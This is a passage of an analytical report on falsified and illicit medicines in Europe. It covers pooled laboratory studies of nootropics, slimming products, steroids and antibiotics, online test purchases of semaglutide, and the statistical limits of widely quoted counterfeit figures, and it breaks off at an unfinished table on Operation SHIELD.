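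BfArM also argued that the verification system would reliably prevent anyone from dispensing the known fake. That is reasonable for a code already recorded as a forgery, provided the pharmacist scans it. The argument is much less reassuring about future fakes, which will carry different copied numbers.

Reports from other countries describe the same trick. In July 2023, three months before the Freiburg warning, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic (2023) reported that people had gone to hospital after using supposed Ozempic from outside the legal supply chain. One of the packs contained an insulin pen. By 20 November, the British regulator had received 16 reports of possible fakes of Ozempic or Saxenda, another Novo Nordisk injection, and had confirmed insulin in five cases, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic/Saxenda*. Reuters' *Fake Ozempic*, which draws on regulators' announcements and documents,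 reports that a different copied batch number, MP5B060, turned up in at least ten countries. These reports make a one-off fraud unlikely, but they cover only fakes that someone noticed and reported.

By 2025 regulators were worried mainly about sales outside the legal chain. DocMorris' *Safe and certified online supply of medicines* (2025) relays an EMA warning about a rise in fakes on fraudulent platforms and social networks, particularly of weight-loss and diabetes injections such as Mounjaro, Wegovy and Ozempic. DocMorris is an online pharmacy and benefits when customers distrust its illegal competitors, but the warning came from the regulator. These sales resemble the Austrian doctor's route more than the wholesalers' because the pens reach the buyer without anyone scanning the pack. The release contains no laboratory results, so it does not show whether forgers were still relabelling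 insulin.

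## Pooled records of suspected illegal products

The European network pools findings from many laboratories on one group of products at a time, such as slimming pills or anabolic steroids, to look for patterns that cannot be seen in a single case like the Ozempic pens. According to Miquel, the network had finished seven of these studies by spring 2025 and was working on an eighth.

### How the laboratories pool their cases

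The network's working group on falsified medicines chooses a product group and a period, which may be several years. Participating laboratories usually search their files for matching products they have already tested, and add new ones as they arrive. Some laboratories collect samples themselves from pharmacies, herbal shops, gyms or websites. Inspectors, customs officers and the police supply other samples. Each laboratory analyses its samples with its preferred methods, and all enter their results in the same template.

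Pooled studies differ from surveys of authorised medicines such as the olanzapine study, in which every laboratory followed a common protocol and reported passes as well as failures. A common protocol would be hard to apply to a pooled study because many samples are unknown powders and capsules, and the laboratories tested some of them years before anyone planned the study.

Laboratories' freedom to choose their methods makes their results harder to compare. If a laboratory in one country searches for 300 substances and a laboratory in another searches for 100, the second may report fewer hidden medicines because its country's supplements are safer or because it looked for fewer substances. Not every laboratory measures the dose, so pooled studies have much better information on which substances turn up than on how much people are swallowing.

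### What the nootropics study found

Nootropics, or smart drugs, are substances people take to improve their memory, concentration, mood or sleep. Vanhee, Deconinck and colleagues (2025), in *The Occurrence of Illicit Smart Drugs or Nootropics in Europe and Australia*, report on 159 samples from January 2020 to September 2024. The number of laboratories is 12 in the title and 13 in the text, probably because the EDQM is the thirteenth institution on the list of authors' affiliations. The laboratories identified 34 molecules.

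| | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| **Who supplied the sample** | Customs or law enforcement, over 74%; routine inspections, 8%; the internet, almost 7%; doping agencies, 5% |
| **Supply chain** | Illegal, 69%; legal, 13%; unknown, 18% |
| **Presented as** | Supplement, 49%; medicine, 32%; bulk raw material, 8%; unknown, the rest |
| **Form** | Capsules or tablets, about 71%; powder, 24%; liquid, 4%; gummies, 1% |

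The 7% figure for the internet covers samples whose recorded origin was the internet, which would include any that a laboratory bought there as a test purchase. More of these products could have been sold online, because a parcel that customs officers stopped may well have contained an online order.

The 13% from the legal supply chain came from pharmacies and ordinary shops. Most of these samples contained too much melatonin or an unauthorised food ingredient such as 5-HTP, which sellers promote for mood and sleep. Regulators do not review supplements before sale as they do medicines, so the company that sells a supplement is mainly responsible for its safety. A company needs permission to use an ingredient that people in the EU did not eat in significant amounts before 15 May 1997, but an inspector may not discover that the company never requested permission until a laboratory analyses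 the product.

Melatonin, a hormone that helps regulate sleep, appeared most often, in 35 samples. The limit for a daily dose from a supplement is 0.3 mg in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1 mg in Italy, Spain and Poland, and 2 mg in France. Australia and some EU countries treat melatonin as a prescription medicine. The lowest amount in the study was 0.5 mg per capsule or tablet, which is above the daily limit in Belgium but within it in Italy. The number of illicit samples in the study therefore depends partly on which countries took part.

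Five other samples would have been over the limit anywhere, as they exceeded the recommended daily maximum of 10 mg by at least a fifth. The strongest had 20.3 mg in one capsule or tablet, twice that maximum. Life-threatening overdoses are very rare in adults, who are more likely to become drowsy, dizzy or confused, but Vanhee and colleagues cite reports of deaths among children.

Miquel's overview lists 25 results for modafinil and 21 for levodopa, which together with melatonin make up about half the total. Modafinil is a stimulant for narcolepsy, and the samples contained 88 to 197 mg per unit, similar to an ordinary dose. Levodopa treats Parkinson's disease. The samples contained far less of it than a treatment dose, and it often came from velvet bean, a plant that is not an authorised food ingredient. A small dose can still affect someone who already takes the medicine. Vanhee and colleagues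 cite a Parkinson's patient who was hospitalised after combining velvet-bean supplements with prescribed levodopa.

The laboratories also received large bags of noopept, phenylpiracetam and phenibut, which doctors in Russia prescribe but regulators in the EU and Australia have not authorised. Some of the powder was close to 100% pure. The usual dose of noopept is 10 mg a day, so a kilogram would last one person more than 270 years. Vanhee and colleagues reasonably conclude that some of the buyers planned to sell the powder.

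About 8% of the samples contained research chemicals, many of which nobody has tested in people. The evidence on one of them, IDRA-21, comes from rats and monkeys. A chemist can measure 12.1 mg of it in a capsule but cannot say whether that dose is low or dangerous, because nobody has established a human dose.

### Medicines in disguise

The finding about supplements probably matters most to doctors. Unlike someone who buys modafinil without a prescription, someone who buys a "brain health" supplement may not know that they are taking a drug. If they develop a racing heart, neither they nor their doctor is likely to suspect the supplement. The review *Medicines in Disguise and How to Find Them* calls the problem underestimated and warns that a hidden ingredient may interact with a medicine the patient already takes.

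The 49% is the share of samples that sellers presented as supplements, and the study also covered supplements that openly declared an ingredient that broke the rules. Gummies accurately labelled as containing 5 mg of melatonin each could count, for example. The share of samples that were medicines sold as supplements, with an active ingredient missing from the label, may therefore be lower.

Slimming products provide clearer evidence of concealment. EDQM's *Study report on Slimming dietary supplements* describes the network's first pooled study, in which 21 laboratories from 20 countries analysed 370 batches of these products from legal and illegal sources. They looked for the withdrawn appetite suppressant sibutramine, its analogues and any other undeclared active ingredient. According to NutraIngredients' *Food supplements are Europe's real counterfeit drug problem says AIFA expert* (2014),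 47% of the samples contained undeclared active ingredients. Most of the products were labelled as herbal products from China.

Swissmedic's *Dangerous slimming products* (2015) gives a higher figure. The Swiss regulator analysed 61 illegally imported slimming products and found undeclared active ingredients in more than three quarters of them and sibutramine in over half. The Swiss rate may be higher because all the samples were illegal imports, whereas the network's laboratories also tested products from legal sellers. Neither figure is the share of all slimming products on sale that contain a hidden medicine.

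The second study covered supplements advertised for sexual potency. According to EDQM's *Study report on Dietary Supplements advertised as Sexual Potency Enhancers*, 20 laboratories from 17 countries took part. They reported any undeclared active ingredient they found and, where possible, estimated its amount. The fourth study dealt with medicines in disguise as a separate category.

### Steroids, unnamed substances and muscle builders

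For its third study, on anabolic steroids, the network compiled only existing results, because laboratories already tested these products regularly for the police and customs. EDQM's *Study report on Illegal Anabolic Steroids* describes the compiled data as likely to be representative of the market at the time.

A collection of police and customs cases is good evidence of what officials seized, but it would represent the market only if they seized a fair cross-section of it. The police may seize steroids mainly from gyms that someone has reported, and customs officers may stop parcels from countries they already distrust. Brands that arrive by other routes would then be missing, however many cases the laboratories added.

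The fifth study covered substances that have no entry in the standard international lists of medicines. According to EDQM's *Study report on Illegal Products containing “non-INN” APIs*, some of the products were not sold as medicines and would normally fall outside medicines surveillance. Deconinck, Vanhee and colleagues published the results in *The occurrence of non-anatomical therapeutic chemical-international nonproprietary name molecules* (2021). Research peptides, which are short protein chains made for laboratory use, were the second most reported category and were found in about 11% of the samples. Only 3% of the samples came from a legal source.

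Deconinck and colleagues also concluded that nootropics and selective androgen receptor modulators (SARMs) were becoming more popular. SARMs are meant to build muscle as testosterone does, but with fewer effects elsewhere in the body. The network followed up on both groups in its next two studies.

*SARMs, Metabolic Modulators* (Barrios, Deconinck and colleagues, 2025) reports the sixth study, which covered SARMs as well as substances that alter how the body uses energy or make it release more growth hormone. Fourteen laboratories in 13 countries reported 324 samples from a five-year period. They found 18 molecules, most often ibutamoren, ligandrol, ostarine, cardarine and andarine. Sellers had presented 65% of the products as medicines and 24% as supplements.

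Only some of the laboratories' results included a dose. Barrios and colleagues infer from these that most samples contained enough to have an effect and that some contained too much. This is plausible, but laboratories may be more likely to measure the dose when a product looks dangerous or the police ask them to, so the unmeasured samples could be weaker.

| | Substances with no official drug name | Muscle-building substances | Nootropics |
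|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to September 2019 | Five years | January 2020 to September 2024 |
| Cases or samples | 1,104 | 324 | 159 |
| From the illegal market | 83% | Most | 69% |
| Presented as medicines | 69% | 65% | 32% |

Much of the difference in the last row may come from the rules about which products to count. The nootropics study covered unauthorised food ingredients and excessive melatonin, both of which typically turn up in supplements. The row is therefore not good evidence of a trend away from fake medicines and towards supplements.

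The counts are also poor evidence of a product's popularity. Laboratories will report more ibutamoren if more people buy it, but also if more laboratories add it to their search lists or if the police raid one large warehouse. The Danish Medicines Agency says the Danish laboratory has received considerably fewer suspected illegal products in the last few years, but doesn't explain why. Danes may be buying fewer of them, or customs may be sending fewer to the laboratory.

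### Seized antibiotics

The eighth study concerns antibiotics from illegal sources. Eight laboratories had registered by spring 2025 and were due to collect results until that September. Their main task was to check whether each product contained the antibiotic named on its label. The network does not appear to have published the results.

*Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics Seized in Belgium* (Vanhee, Degrève and colleagues, 2026), a national study from Belgium's control laboratory, covers almost the same period. The researchers tested 40 samples that the country's medicines agency had seized. They checked identity and also measured dose, dissolution, leftover solvents, and contamination with bacteria and fungi.

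Nearly 43% of the samples failed at least one test. Seven contained the wrong amount of an active ingredient, and one of these contained no clavulanic acid, although its label listed 125 mg. Clavulanic acid protects amoxicillin from an enzyme that some bacteria use to destroy it, so treatment could fail if clavulanic acid is missing.

Ten of the 35 samples that the chemists could test for dissolution released their active ingredient too slowly or incompletely. The wrong dose explained only three of these failures. The other seven samples would have passed a test of identity and content, but a patient who took them might have absorbed too little to kill the bacteria. Low doses of an antibiotic also encourage resistance, because the hardier bacteria survive and multiply. If the network tests mainly for identity in its study, as planned, it will miss this kind of fault.

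The 43% is a real failure rate because the chemists also reported the samples that passed, but it applies to an unusual group of products. Officials examined thousands of parcels and found antibiotics in hundreds. The chemists kept only samples with more than 20 doses that were not part of an open investigation, which left out small personal orders and perhaps the most serious criminal cases. They also excluded copies of medicines that are authorised in Belgium. Most of the products seem to have been medicines without EU approval, some of which may be legal elsewhere. Vanhee and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

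An earlier study, *Operation Resistance*, counted about 21,000 tablets, capsules and other doses of antibiotics that European countries seized during one week of Operation Pangea, an international campaign against illegal medicines. The average shipment looked too large for one person, which suggests that many buyers planned to resell. The study does not establish how much reaches users. Estimating that from seizures would require knowing what share of parcels officers catch. About 189,000 doses got through that week if officers catch one in ten, but about two million if they catch one in a hundred.

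### Why the nootropics study has no failure rate

The Belgian chemists could calculate a failure rate because they also counted the samples that passed. The nootropics study left out products that were sold as containing a nootropic but did not, melatonin products whose dose nobody had measured, and products containing only authorised ingredients such as caffeine or ginseng.

The pooled record can't show failure rates because every sample in it is a positive by definition. If one laboratory tests 50 "memory" supplements and finds an illicit substance in five, and another tests five and finds one in all of them, both enter five samples in the template. Their failure rates are 10% and 100%, but the pooled record is the same for both. Adding more laboratories or more years doesn't solve this problem, because they too would add only positives.

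The exclusion also leaves out a type of fraud. A seller who sells flour capsules as modafinil has falsified a medicine, but the study would not count the capsules because they contain no nootropic. The buyer is probably in less danger than someone who takes an untested chemical, but the study can't show how often people who order smart drugs get what they paid for.

The pooled percentages have the same weakness as the raw counts. Over 74% of the nootropics samples came from customs or law enforcement, but that share reflects how the laboratories got their samples. It would fall if Australia's customs service sent all its suspect parcels to a different laboratory, even if people kept buying the same products. In most countries, other laboratories test some of the seizures, and in some countries the control laboratory does not test supplements.

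### Six suspect products and 24 sleep supplements

The Danish results for 2025 show the effect of selection. The laboratory found undeclared active ingredients in four of six suspected illegal products, but in none of the 24 sleep supplements. The two groups were different kinds of product, but selection could produce the same gap even if both came from the same market.

Suppose a country has 10,000 supplements on sale, of which 100 (1%) contain a hidden medicine. Officials flag products that look suspicious, for instance because the label names no manufacturer or promises results overnight. They flag 40 of the 100 adulterated products, and also 20 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flagged products that contain a hidden medicine is then:

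40 ÷ (40 + 20) = 67%

A laboratory that tests six of the flagged products should expect four positives. If 1% of supplements on the whole market are adulterated, a laboratory that picks 24 at random has a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of finding them all clean. Both Danish results are therefore what one would expect in such a market.

Other rates of adulteration could produce the same pair of results. The table keeps the 60 flagged products, 40 of them adulterated, and changes only the number of adulterated products in the market.

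| Adulterated products among 10,000 | Share of these that officials flag | Positives among flagged products | Chance that 24 random products are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 100 (1%) | 40% | 67% | 79% |
| 500 (5%) | 8% | 67% | 29% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 4% | 67% | 8% |

The third column is the same in every row, so the positive rate among suspect products cannot show which row is true. It depends mainly on how well officials choose the products to test. If customs officers could recognise adulterated products perfectly, they would send the laboratory only those, and the positive rate would rise to 100% without any change in the market.

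The 24 supplements are only slightly more informative about the market. By the formula used for the olanzapine samples, 24 clean results from a random sample would put a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the adulteration rate. But the Danish sample was not random. The authorities selected it from registered supplements, and a company that hides a medicine in its capsules has good reason not to register them. The clean results are therefore mildly reassuring about registered sleep supplements in Denmark, but they provide almost no evidence about capsules posted by an unknown seller.

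If Denmark had contributed these results to a pooled study like the one on nootropics, the study would have omitted the 24 clean supplements. It could have included the four that tested positive if they belonged to the product group.

### What the studies set out to show

The researchers who run these studies know that their samples are not random, but argue that they don't need a random sample to show what is in circulation. Vanhee and colleagues list two limitations: few laboratories took part, and customs and the police supplied most of the samples. They claim only that illicit nootropics are circulating in Europe and Australia.

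This defence holds for most of the findings. One confirmed capsule with 20.3 mg of melatonin proves that such capsules exist. Without knowing how common a product is, a laboratory that has never looked for noopept can add it to the substances it tests for, and a doctor can ask a patient with unexplained symptoms about supplements. A review before approval could not have supplied this information, because the sellers never submitted the products to a medicines regulator.

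The defence does not cover everything in the nootropics paper. The aim stated in its introduction is to "quantify and characterise the prevalence" of illicit nootropics, which is a claim about frequency. Miquel similarly describes pooled studies as a way to map the extent of such products and raise public awareness. Vanhee and colleagues also suggest that their samples are a very small fraction of a booming market. That is probably true, since nobody intercepts every parcel, but the study has no data on the market's size or growth.

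The distinction matters for the authors' call for stronger monitoring and routine screening of supplements. The finding that some supplements contain untested chemicals supports at least some monitoring. How much a government should spend on it, compared with inspecting food or testing authorised medicines, depends on how many people take these products and how many are harmed, which a study containing only positive results cannot show.

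The studies would be more useful if each laboratory also used the template to report how many products in the group it tested, including those that tested negative, and why it chose each sample. The network could then publish separate rates of positive results for police seizures, routine inspections and random purchases. A change in the rate for random purchases might reflect a change in the market, though the rate for police seizures would still not describe the market. Looking up old negative results would take staff time, so it would be easier to start with new samples.

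The network could try this in future studies. Miquel lists proposals for studies on melatonin, abortion pills, Botox, HIV prevention medicines, numbing creams and the class of weight-loss injections that includes semaglutide. Denmark's laboratory has already built a screening method for these injections and used it in two cases where the labelling was unknown. It identified semaglutide in both.

### The Know-X database

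Pooled studies appear years after the first samples arrive. The network has used a database called Know-X since March 2014 to exchange findings faster. According to the EDQM, it combines test reports from control laboratories with reports on falsified medicines from customs, the police and health authorities. In 2018 the EDQM released an easier-to-use version and developed a module for rapid alerts. If a laboratory in Sweden finds a new substance in a slimming capsule, a laboratory in Spain can look up the report and test for the same substance the next day.

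Laboratories reported 293 cases to Know-X in 2024, by Miquel's count, of which 183 (62%) concerned anabolic steroids. The share of steroids among Europe's illegal medicines may be different, because a few laboratories that handle many steroid cases for the police could account for most of the total. The network's 68 members reported an average of about four cases each, and many may have reported none.

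Only the authorities that contribute to Know-X may read it. The EDQM gives no reason for this on its page, but there are obvious ones. A public report could warn a seller that the police are investigating, or damage a company whose packaging a forger copied. It could also show manufacturers of illegal products which sildenafil analogues the laboratories had already identified.

The restriction also prevents doctors and poison centres from searching the database when a patient falls ill after taking a supplement, though an authority can still issue a public warning. Independent researchers cannot count the cases, check for duplicates or see which countries send reports. The Danish Medicines Agency likewise omits the list of individual cases from the public version of its annual report, so readers learn that four products contained undeclared ingredients but not which ingredients.

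The few Know-X figures that become public are therefore hard to check. In the NutraIngredients article, an expert from AIFA, the Italian medicines agency, cites the database to argue that fakes are mainly a problem of the illegal supply chain. He says that 4,000 of more than 5,000 suspicious products were counterfeit or falsified, and that only 23 of those 4,000 came from the legal chain. The article is dated October 2014 but attributes the figures to 2017, so one of the dates must be wrong, and an outsider cannot look up which.

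Even if the figures are accurate, 23 out of 4,000 doesn't show that the legal chain is almost free of fakes, or measure the difference between the two chains. If customs officers supply most of the samples, most of the fakes found will come from parcels, however many there are in pharmacies. Other evidence does support the expert's conclusion. For example, German pharmacists searched for more fake Ozempic pens and found none.

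Know-X is not a complete record of European cases either. According to GMP Compliance's *Report on Trends in the Falsification of Medicines*, which summarises a European Commission report, countries do not report falsification cases centrally at EU level. Partly for this reason, the Commission could not fully assess whether the Falsified Medicines Directive works.

The EDQM could publish yearly totals by ingredient, product type, country and source without identifying sellers or open investigations. It could delay publishing the names of new analogues until most laboratories could detect them. The totals would not show how common illegal products are, but outsiders could use them to check the figures officials quote and see which countries report almost nothing.

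## Test purchases from internet sellers

Pooled records leave out products that passed, and they depend on which parcels officials happened to stop. Researchers can avoid both problems with test purchases, ordering medicines as ordinary customers would. They choose the sellers and can count every order, including products that pass and parcels that never arrive.

### Licensed pharmacies and other sellers

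Many online pharmacies are legal. *Unlocking the benefits of online access to prescription medicines*, from EFNA, which represents neurology patients, explains that any pharmacy selling medicines online in the EU must display a common logo that links to a national register. Anyone can copy the logo, so a buyer has to click on it and check that it leads to the pharmacy's entry on the authority's own website. The entry confirms that the pharmacy may sell medicines online, but it does not verify the contents of a particular pack.

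Some EU countries let legal pharmacies sell prescription medicines online, and others do not. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Note on Farmakeio judgment* (2026), Greek ministers went further in April 2022 by limiting online sales of non-prescription medicines to a subcategory that contained no products on the Greek market, which amounted to a ban. A Greek pharmacy challenged the decision, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice. Because the rules differ, researchers who call a seller illegal have to say which country's rules they applied.

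### From a search to six orders

A team led from the University of Pécs in Hungary placed six online orders for semaglutide in August and September 2023. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers* (Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes every step, so readers can see how each choice affected the result. A shorter report, *Safety and Risk Assessment of No-Prescription Online Semaglutide Purchases* (Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), covers the same six orders.

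The team searched Google and Bing for phrases such as "buy Ozempic" and "buy Ozempic without prescription". They cleared the browser's history before each search and set its location to the countries in the study. The searches imitate those of a customer who may already want to avoid a doctor. Someone who follows an advertisement on social media would find different sellers, which the study did not cover.

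The searches produced 1,080 links, of which 317 led to online pharmacies. Of those, 183 (58%) led to legal pharmacies and 134 (42%) led to 59 illegal ones. The 42% is a share of links, not of sellers or customers, and one seller can have many links.

The team used two American databases of online pharmacies to decide which sellers were illegal. Eleven of the 59 sites were in neither database. Two pharmacists checked unlisted sites by hand for a prescription requirement, a postal address, proper patient information and, above all, a valid registration with a regulator.

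The team then chose six sellers. They left out sites that asked for a prescription, would not deliver to Hungary or the United States, or charged more than $200 for a vial or pen. From the rest, they took the sites with the most links and the lowest prices. They were looking for high-risk sellers that a customer would easily find, so the results do not represent all 59 illegal sites. More expensive sellers might have sent better products or better copies.

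Three of the six sellers offered Ozempic pens. The other three sold vials of freeze-dried semaglutide powder, which the buyer has to mix with water and inject. None asked for a prescription or any information about the buyer's health.

Paying was harder than ordering. Only two sellers took card payment at the time of ordering. The others emailed instructions, and those who accepted PayPal told the buyer to mark the payment as a transfer to friends or family, which hides that it is a purchase. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Antimicrobial Drugs Sold by Online Pharmacies*, an American-led study of antibiotics, describes an email suggesting that the buyer tell the bank the money was for putting family photos on a CD. A public authority that can pay only by official card could not buy some of these sellers' products to test them.

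The buyer's identity can also affect what arrives. A seller who recognises a regulator's address or payment card may cancel the order or send a better product than usual. The test purchase would then not show what other customers receive.

### Parcels that never arrived

All three vials arrived, but none of the pens did. The pen sellers sent the team to fake courier websites, where tracking numbers showed the parcels stuck at customs. The sellers then demanded more money to release them, including $1,200 for "insurance" and €450 for "x-ray custom stamps". Hungary's customs administration confirmed that the parcels did not exist.

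Half of the researchers' orders yielded no product they could test, and a report limited to tested products would have left those orders out. Paying for a pen that does not exist is also a failure for the customer, although it is probably less dangerous than receiving a pen from one of these sellers and injecting the contents.

The results of the six orders can be reported in very different ways. All three delivered products contained semaglutide, so one could report that no fakes without the active ingredient turned up. One could also report that every delivery failed, because none was an authorised medicine with the dose on its label, or that none of the six customers would have received what a pharmacy supplies.

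Non-delivery is common elsewhere too. In the antibiotics study, researchers placed orders with 27 online pharmacies and completed 13 of them. Two of the 13 were frauds, and 11 packages arrived. The researchers counted each pill as a sample, which gave 1,373 "product samples". Pills in one package probably come from the same source, so the number of independent results is much closer to 11 than to 1,373.

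Some test purchases arrive but cannot be traced to a seller or tested. *Assessing Website Pharmacy Drug Quality*, a study of medicines for the American market, reports that 152 orders arrived from 55 websites. The researchers could not match the packaging from 14 of those websites to the orders they had placed, so they could not tell which seller had sent which order. They tested samples from only 121 orders, partly because they had no reference standard for some of the forms that arrived, such as tablets in place of capsules.

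The Pécs team guarded against this by photographing and filming each order. They had parcels sent directly to Hungary where possible, and otherwise to California, from where a courier took them on to Hungary. All three vials came from addresses in the United States, so the study is weak evidence about sellers based in Europe, even though a European team did the testing.

### What was in the vials

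The researchers inspected the packaging against a 22-point checklist. Genuine Ozempic scored 22, and the three vials scored 8 or 9. The scores are a limited measure of quality because several points concern registration, such as whether the trade name is legally registered. An unapproved vial would lose those points even if its contents were perfect.

Next, chemists measured the semaglutide by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. PharmaValid, a company in Budapest, tested the powder for living microbes and for endotoxin, fragments of bacterial cell walls that can cause fever when injected.

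| | 1 mg vial | 2 mg vial | 3 mg vial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured semaglutide | 1.34 mg | 2.77 mg | 3.86 mg |
| Amount above the label | 34% | 39% | 29% |
| Total powder in the vial | 14.9 mg | 19.3 mg | 50.1 mg |
| Semaglutide as a share of the powder | 9.0% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Endotoxin units per mg | Below 2.87 | 8.95 | Below 2.16 |

Unlike the relabelled insulin pens of 2023, the vials contained semaglutide. But someone who mixed the 2 mg vial according to its label and measured out a starting dose of 0.25 mg would inject about 0.35 mg. The genuine pen contained 5% more semaglutide than its label stated. The extra semaglutide in the vial is the clearest fault the chemists found, since it does not depend on how one interprets the other tests.

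The purity result is harder to interpret. The sellers claimed at least 99%, whereas Ashraf and colleagues report 7.7% to 14.4%, calculated as the weight of semaglutide divided by the weight of all the powder. By that measure, a good 100 mg tablet with 10 mg of active ingredient would be 10% pure. The sellers may have meant that 99% of the peptide in the vial was semaglutide, which is consistent with the single peptide signal the chemists saw in each sample.

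Nobody identified the other 85% to 92% of the powder. The researchers suspect small impurities left behind by poor purification. It could also be a filler such as mannitol, which manufacturers often add to freeze-dried injections for bulk. The chemists recorded only signals between 300 and 2,200, a range that excludes mannitol with an added proton, which would appear at 183. The published tests therefore don't show whether the rest of the powder is harmless or toxic.

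According to the paper's abstract, the laboratory detected endotoxin in all three samples, but two of the three values are upper limits. Only the 2 mg vial had a measured value, which was 8.95 units per milligram. The usual pharmacopoeia limit for non-spinal injections is 5 units per kilogram of body weight per hour, or 350 units per hour for a 70 kg person. Even if the 8.95 applies to every milligram of powder, the whole vial held about 173 units. This suggests careless production, but not an obvious danger at a normal dose. The laboratory found no living microbes in any of the vials.

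Ashraf and colleagues call the vials substandard, falsified and counterfeit. "Unauthorised" fits better than "substandard", because the WHO uses "substandard" for authorised medicines. Two of the sellers presented their vials as laboratory chemicals that people should not inject, but their product pages described effects such as weight loss, which gives buyers a reason to ignore the warning.

Three vials are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if the team had picked them at random, three failures out of three would be consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. The purchases show that in 2023 a customer could easily buy an unapproved injection containing over a third more semaglutide than its label stated.

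### Who may buy under a false name

In studies in 2011, 2014 and 2016, the Pécs researchers found sellers offering medicines that were in short supply but did not buy from them, for safety, ethical and legal reasons. They later bought as private customers. Officials who hide who they work for when making test purchases need a clearer legal basis.

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities acquire samples of many products, including medical devices and cosmetics, under a cover identity, but it does not apply to medicines. Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 lets consumer protection authorities make test purchases under a cover identity to enforce a list of consumer laws, which includes the rules on advertising medicines. Directive 2001/83/EC, on human medicines, provides for unannounced inspections and for control laboratories to test samples, but it does not mention covert purchases.

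Whether a medicines inspector may order a vial under an invented name depends largely on national law. In Britain, an officer who builds up a relationship with a seller needs authorisation as an undercover source under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, but one who makes a single online purchase without corresponding privately with the seller generally does not. The Pécs sellers moved the conversation to WhatsApp to discuss payment and customs fees, so a purchase that began as a simple online order could have come to require authorisation.

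Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, warns in *The threat of falsified medicines* (2024) that organised criminals also take advantage of the lack of uniform criminal enforcement in the EU.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)7 on good practice in supplying medicines online or by other remote means. According to the Council of Europe's *Decision of the MEDICRIME Committee* (2023), the recommendation's drafters asked the parties to the MEDICRIME Convention for an opinion in May 2023. Such recommendations do not bind governments, so this one cannot by itself give inspectors the power to buy medicines covertly.

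European regulators and control laboratories buy online, but they seem to publish few studies that follow every order from search to laboratory. One public example concerns medical devices. According to Swissmedic's *COVID-19 pandemic*, the Swiss regulator received 51 reports about rapid coronavirus tests between February and June 2021. It checked online shops, made test purchases from suppliers in Switzerland and banned the sale of the tests in 15 cases. Those cases make up 29% of the reports, but this figure is not a failure rate for the tests Swissmedic bought.

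Regulators more often report on parcels that other people ordered. Swissmedic's *Successful operation in control campaign against illegal trading in medicinal products* (2024) describes a campaign in which Swiss authorities inspected 1,009 suspicious consignments and seized 246. Erection drugs were found in 767 of the consignments, and 18% of those were too strong. The report gives the number of parcels inspected, which pooled records lack, but officers had already picked out those parcels as suspicious. It also omits customers who paid and received nothing, because an order the seller never posted cannot reach customs.

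### The claim that half of online medicines are fake

*Counterfeit Medicines* (2006), a short paper of estimates, states that medicines from websites that conceal their physical address are counterfeit in over 50% of cases. This estimate does not cover legal pharmacies with an address and a register entry. For two decades, articles have nonetheless repeated that about half of the medicines sold by internet pharmacies are fake, a figure that goes back at least to the 2006 paper.

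The paper gives no reference for the 50% figure and does not state how many websites, orders or tests it is based on. The paper also rejects an older claim that 10% of the world's medicines are counterfeit, partly because later studies could not reproduce that figure, a criticism that applies equally to the 50%.

IMPACT, an anti-counterfeiting taskforce that the WHO set up in 2006, repeated the estimate in a brochure and added that its ranges were not meant to be exact. PR Newswire's *Up to 50% of Medicines Sold Through Rogue Web Sites are Fake* changed "over 50%" to "up to 50%", which made half the maximum instead of the minimum.

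In 2008 the European Alliance for Access to Safe Medicines, a campaign group, examined more than 100 online pharmacies and found that 62% of the medicines it bought were counterfeit, according to Digital Health's *Online pharmacies a 'counterfeiting superhighway'* (2008). *Counterfeit phosphodiesterase type 5 inhibitors pose significant safety risks*, a review of counterfeit erectile dysfunction drugs, reports that the group placed two orders of 18 different prescription medicines and that 38% of the products were genuine branded medicines.

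The 62% therefore appears to include everything that was not a genuine branded product. That could include an unapproved generic with the right ingredient and an accurate label, which is illegal to sell but not falsified. The sample was also small. Two orders of 18 would give at most 36 products, and 38% of 36 is not a whole number, so the group probably based its percentages on fewer. If about 34 products had been chosen at random, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 45% to 76%. The sample was not random, because the buyers ordered without a prescription, which excluded pharmacies that follow the law.

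Another common figure is the share of websites that operate illegally. A 2026 survey paper on weight-loss injections, *Investigating GLP-1 sourcing preferences on social media and motivations for use*, cites an American pharmacy association's estimate of nearly 95% for sites offering prescription-only drugs. Suppose 95 illegal sites each send ten parcels a week and five legal sites each send 1,000. The illegal sites would make up 95% of the sites but send only 16% of the parcels. If some illegal sites post genuine medicines, the share of parcels containing a fake would be lower still.

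The Pécs researchers estimated that 30 websites linked to illegal selling had 4.7 million visits between July and September 2023, with 58% going to the top five sites and less than 2% to the bottom five. A study that bought once from each site would give the bottom five a sixth of the weight in its results. Visits are only a rough guide to sales, because many visitors buy nothing or buy something else.

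To estimate the share of online medicines that are fake, researchers would have to sample purchases at random from legal and illegal sellers, in proportion to sales, and count orders that never arrive. None of the European figures is based on sampling close to this. *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, which used better sampling in Indonesia, found that 8.0% of medicines bought online failed laboratory tests, compared with 8.3% of those from physical sellers.

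The Indonesian researchers did not class any sample as falsified on test results alone. Companies then compared 578 samples with their manufacturing records and confirmed 21 as falsified. Unregulated internet sellers had supplied 15 of the 21, although online medicines were no worse on average. Only seven of the 21 had failed a pharmacopoeial test, so the laboratory would have passed the other 14. Indonesia's market differs from Europe's, so the percentages do not carry over, but European laboratories probably also need to have samples checked against company records.

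### What Operation SHIELD VI counted

Police and customs report much larger figures than any test purchase study. Europol, the EU's police agency, leads Operation SHIELD, a yearly campaign against illegal medicines and doping substances. In the sixth edition, OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, coordinated customs authorities from 14 member states. Thirty countries took part between April and November 2025, and the authorities prosecuted more than 3,350 people, according to Wahl (2026) in *Successful Crackdown on Pharmaceutical Crime (Operation SHIELD VI)*.

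The table compares Europol's totals, from The Brussels Times' *Europol crackdown on fake medicines uncovers €33m haul*, with those for the previous edition, from eucrim's *OLAF's Operational Work January-July 2025*.

| | SHIELD V, April to November 2024 | SHIELD VI, April to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
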